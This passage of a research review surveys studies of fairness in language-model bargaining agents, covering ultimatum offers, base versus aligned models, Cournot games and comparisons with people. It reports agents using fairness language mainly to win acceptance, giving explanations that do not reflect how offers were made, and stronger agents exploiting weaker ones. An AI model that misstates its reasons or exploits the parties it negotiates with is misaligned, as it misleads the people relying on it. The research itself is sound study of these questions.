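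Araujo and Uhlig also had the models explain their offers. The explanations mostly mentioned fairness as a way to get the offer accepted. Many models moved away from equal splits when the sum or the opponent changed but kept using fairness language. Mistral advised a person who faced an AI that "a fair proposition could be keeping $1 for myself", which left $9 for the AI. As Araujo and Uhlig warn, a model's stated reasons are not reliable evidence of how it arrived at its offer, but these explanations do show that a model can call a very unequal division fair.

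### Whether training teaches fairness

Language models first learn to predict text, which produces a base model. Developers then usually train the model further to give answers that people approve of, which produces an aligned model. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that this second stage caused the very generous offers, because it rewards politeness and helpfulness, but they did not compare models before and after that training.

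Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, did make that comparison for a different purpose. They took 120 pairs of base and aligned models and tested which model in each pair better predicted 10,050 decisions people made in multi-round games. In a bargaining game, for example, they gave a model the conversation up to the point where a person had to accept or reject an offer, and recorded the probability it assigned to each answer. The table counts the pairs in which each version predicted better, leaving out pairs that gave unusable or uninformative predictions.

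| Decisions to predict | Base model better | Aligned model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over a sum of money, all rounds | 75 | 4 |
| Bargaining, first round only | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| Price negotiation, all rounds | 25 | 1 |
| All four kinds of multi-round game | 213 | 22 |
| Two-player games that people played once | 14 | 57 |

Shapira and colleagues conclude that the second stage of training gives models a "normative bias". Aligned models predict well when people behave as a theory or norm would suggest, as they often do in a single decision, but poorly once people start to retaliate, return favours and respond to what happened earlier. Telling the models to take on a fairness-minded character did not change this, and base models still did better in 98 of 102 comparisons.

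This is only indirect evidence about equal splits, because Shapira and colleagues tested models' predictions of what people would do, and a model may act differently from how it predicts people will act. "Normative" also does not always mean fair. In the one-shot games, the aligned models' predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, which in the ultimatum game leaves the responder with almost nothing. The study does show that the second stage of training changes how models represent bargaining. Testing whether it makes agents propose more equal splits would require base and aligned versions of the same model to play the same game, which is difficult because base models are poor at following a game's instructions.

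### Fairness reasoning in games without messages

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) found that Google's Gemini Pro agents reasoned about fairness while playing two games over several rounds, even though they could not send messages. This suggests that agents don't use fairness only to persuade a partner.

In the first game, the agents bid for shares of a network's capacity. Each pays its bid and receives a share in proportion to it. Suppose the whole capacity is worth 2 to each of two agents. If both bid 0.5, each gets half the capacity, worth 1, and keeps 0.5 after paying. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half but keeps 0.9. Bids of 0.5 are the Nash equilibrium, but the agents lowered their bids over repeated play. After bidding 0.1 against its partner's 0.2, one agent decided to keep its bid at 0.1, which it described as an invitation to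 match it and "equalize our profits".

The other was a Cournot game, in which firms choose how much to produce and a higher total lowers the price for everyone. Two identical agents began at the equilibrium of 5 units each. By the fifth round, both had cut production to 3.75 units, an equal split of the total that maximises their combined profit. Each then earned about 28 points per round instead of 25.

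The agents gave up this restraint when it was no longer profitable. One raised its production in the ninth of ten rounds and in the last round chose whatever maximised its own profit. When the researchers made production much more valuable to one agent than to the other, the agents also switched abruptly from matching each other to playing selfishly. An agent that valued equality for its own sake would have no reason to drop it in the final round, so fairness here looks more like a means of sustaining cooperation.

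The prompt may explain some of the cooperation. In the network game, agents had a prompt with the statement that everyone would gain if they all lowered their bids, and with advice to match low bids and punish high ones. Yao, Chen and Zhang summarise the agents' behaviour with two weights, one for the other agents' profits and one for keeping everyone's actions similar. Each observed action gives them one equation for two unknown weights, so the fitted values depend on their assumptions about which weight was active.

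Yao, Chen and Zhang report that when agents did not know each other's values, each assumed that the other valued things as it did. For two agents with the same values, equal quantities mean equal payoffs, and in the Cournot game they also gave the highest joint profit. If agents make the same assumption in the shared-pool game, five units each will seem both fair and sensible until they learn that their projects differ. That would explain why showing them the projects had such a large effect on equal splits. It would also mean that missing information and a learned habit both contribute to equal splits, because agents rely on the habit when they lack the information.

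### How models compare with people

A model that had simply absorbed human ideas of fairness should judge allocations much as people do. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the fairest way to divide a few goods among other people. They gave each model ten problems from an earlier questionnaire, 100 times each.

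One of their illustrations shows what is at stake. Two people value three goods as follows:

| | First good | Second good | Third good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 45 | 20 | 35 |
| Person 2 | 35 | 40 | 25 |

If Person 1 gets the third good, Person 2 gets the first and nobody gets the second, both payoffs are 35. If Person 1 gets the first and third goods and Person 2 gets the second, their payoffs are 80 and 40. In the questionnaire problems, people often chose the division with the smallest gap in payoffs. The models rarely did unless that division was also envy-free. But GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently chose equal payoffs when the researchers listed the possible allocations and asked for the fairest.

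These two models therefore favoured equality when it was on a list of options but failed to produce it when they had to search for it. This fits the effort explanation. Dividing something into equal quantities takes no search, which may be why agents in the shared-pool game divided the stone equally instead of looking for a plan with equal rewards.

In the September 2026 study by Han and colleagues, models judging their own shares nearly always accepted envy-free allocations and were stricter than people about other allocations. In one version of the task, they could see how much the others valued each bundle and could swap with one of them. When a swap would benefit both sides, every model made it in over 80% of cases, while people did so in under half. Most models never made a swap that helped someone else at their own expense, but a substantial fraction of people did.

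These models traded readily when the gains were apparent, so neither result suggests that they sacrifice value for equality. Han and colleagues also read the written reasoning of three models and found that the standard each applied depended largely on the question. The models usually compared a share with a proportional or an envy-free share when asked whether it was acceptable. When asked whether they wanted to swap, they mostly considered their own payoff, unless the allocation was already envy-free. An agent in a negotiation faces both kinds of question, so it may apply one standard when it discusses whether a plan is fair and another when it later decides what to buy.

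In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that people favoured equal quantities more than AI agents did when trading. In the study, 216 people traded coloured chips in groups of three, and groups of GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro agents played from the same starting positions. Each player began with ten chips of each colour. A green chip was worth $0.50 to everyone, while each player had a private value between $0.10 and $1.00 for every other colour. Each game had nine proposals in total, each offering chips of one colour for chips of another.

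In the version with three colours, people achieved 59% of the possible gains and GPT-4o agents 62%. People's offers clustered around one chip for one chip, while the GPT-4o agents often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one, and made more proposals that would have lost them money. A third kind of player, a program that the researchers wrote to maximise its own expected gain, usually asked for more chips than it offered. Other players often rejected its proposals, but groups of these programs still achieved the highest gains, up to 80% in the simplest version.

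One-for-one trades are easy to propose, but players who stick to them can miss deals that would benefit both sides. Suppose that a blue chip is worth $0.20 to its owner and $0.45 to another player, and a green chip is worth $0.50 to both. Trading one blue chip for one green chip would cost the buyer $0.05. Trading three blue chips for two green ones would earn the owner $0.40 and the buyer $0.35. People reported about the same mental effort whether the game had two, three or four colours. Qian and colleagues take this as a sign that they relied on a fixed rule. If so, people may also use equal quantities partly to save effort.

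Qian and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the models' concessions: training on cooperative dialogue, caution when they receive no feedback, and a learned dislike of unequal outcomes. Their experiment was not designed to distinguish between these. Both models date from 2024, and the players could not send messages, so they could not appeal to fairness. The results do show that an accommodating model may give more away instead of splitting equally.

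### Preferring equality and arguing from fairness

An agent that prefers equal outcomes should behave differently from one that only uses fairness as an argument. The first should choose equal shares even when there is nobody to persuade, and should accept some loss to get them. The second may call its proposal fair whatever the shares are, and has no reason to choose equal shares when they do not help it.

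The evidence that AI agents generally prefer equal splits is weak. GPT-5 Mini offered very little in the ultimatum game, Gemini agents stopped cooperating at the end of the Cournot game, and most of the models that Han and colleagues tested never gave anything up for another player. The strongest evidence for a general preference is that two models chose equal payoffs from a list, but the researchers had asked them which allocation was fairest, and the models had nothing to lose.

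There is more support for the idea that agents use fairness as an argument. The explanations that Araujo and Uhlig collected mostly described fairness as a way to win acceptance, and purchases were unequal in more than a quarter of the shared-pool game rounds with fairness appeals. Agents can also argue from a principle without following it in their allocations. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) gave agents an ethical framework, such as helping the worst-off first, and had them debate how to allocate hospital resources. The agents' allocations did not consistently follow the framework, which Chaki and colleagues attribute to leanings the models already had.

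The shared-pool game could provide a better test. If an agent prefers equality, it should bring up fairness in its private reasoning as well as in its messages. If it mainly uses fairness to persuade, it should bring it up more often in its messages. A second test is how often agents bought identical amounts in the silent games, where they could not have been trying to persuade anyone, although some matches would be coincidences. Yao and colleagues report neither figure.

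Currently, the most plausible explanation for equal splits in the shared-pool game is that agents assume their partners are like themselves when they lack information, and propose an equal split because it is quick and hard to object to. They probably learned in training that such a proposal sounds reasonable. Perfunctory fairness fell sharply when the projects were visible, which fits this explanation but not a strong preference for equal quantities.

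### Whether stronger models behave differently

More capable agents should notice more easily that an equal split is wasteful. Yao and colleagues ran extra games that offer some support for this. Qwen 3.6 Plus, playing against itself, reached the optimum in 63.9% of rounds at a compatibility ratio of 0.8 and 79.2% at 1.0. The weaker Qwen 3.5 Flash reached it in 43.8% of rounds at both ratios. The researchers do not report data on equal splits or fairness appeals for the stronger model, so it is unclear whether fewer perfunctory splits contributed to its better results.

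A more capable agent may also use its advantage against a weaker partner. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran more than 5,000 games with over 30 models. Groups of up to ten agents divided items, bargained over treaties or decided how to spend a shared budget. The researchers measured a model's capability by its rating on LMArena, a site where users vote on which of two answers is better, and by how much it could reason before acting.

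As capability rose, the agents achieved more in total, but stronger agents also took more from weaker ones. Zhang and colleagues place the shift from fair to exploitative play within the range of current leading models. For example, two weak agents might earn 40 points each out of a possible 100 between them. If a much stronger agent replaced one of them, the pair might earn 95, with 65 for the stronger agent and 30 for the weaker. Efficiency would rise from 80% to 95%, but the weaker agent would earn 10 points less.

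Treaty bargaining was less sensitive to differences in capability than the other two games. Reasoning more before acting did not reliably improve an agent's results. In this study, "fair" describes how the agents divided the gains, so the crossover does not show that stronger agents talk about fairness less. They might stop appealing to fairness because they have better arguments, or they might keep doing it to make an unequal deal sound acceptable.

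Greater capability has not brought models closer to human judgements of fairness either. GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest model that Han and colleagues tested, matched individual people's answers 60.9% of the time, compared with 67.4% for Phi-4-14B, a small open model. Han and colleagues warn that a model with stricter standards than the people it represents may reject deals that those people would have accepted.

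The counts of fairness appeals in the shared-pool game come from three models weaker than the leading ones of late 2026, so the counts and their link with missed optima may not hold for stronger agents. Yao and colleagues have put the game online in a form that lets others run new models, so researchers could repeat the count with the same scenarios and labelling rule.
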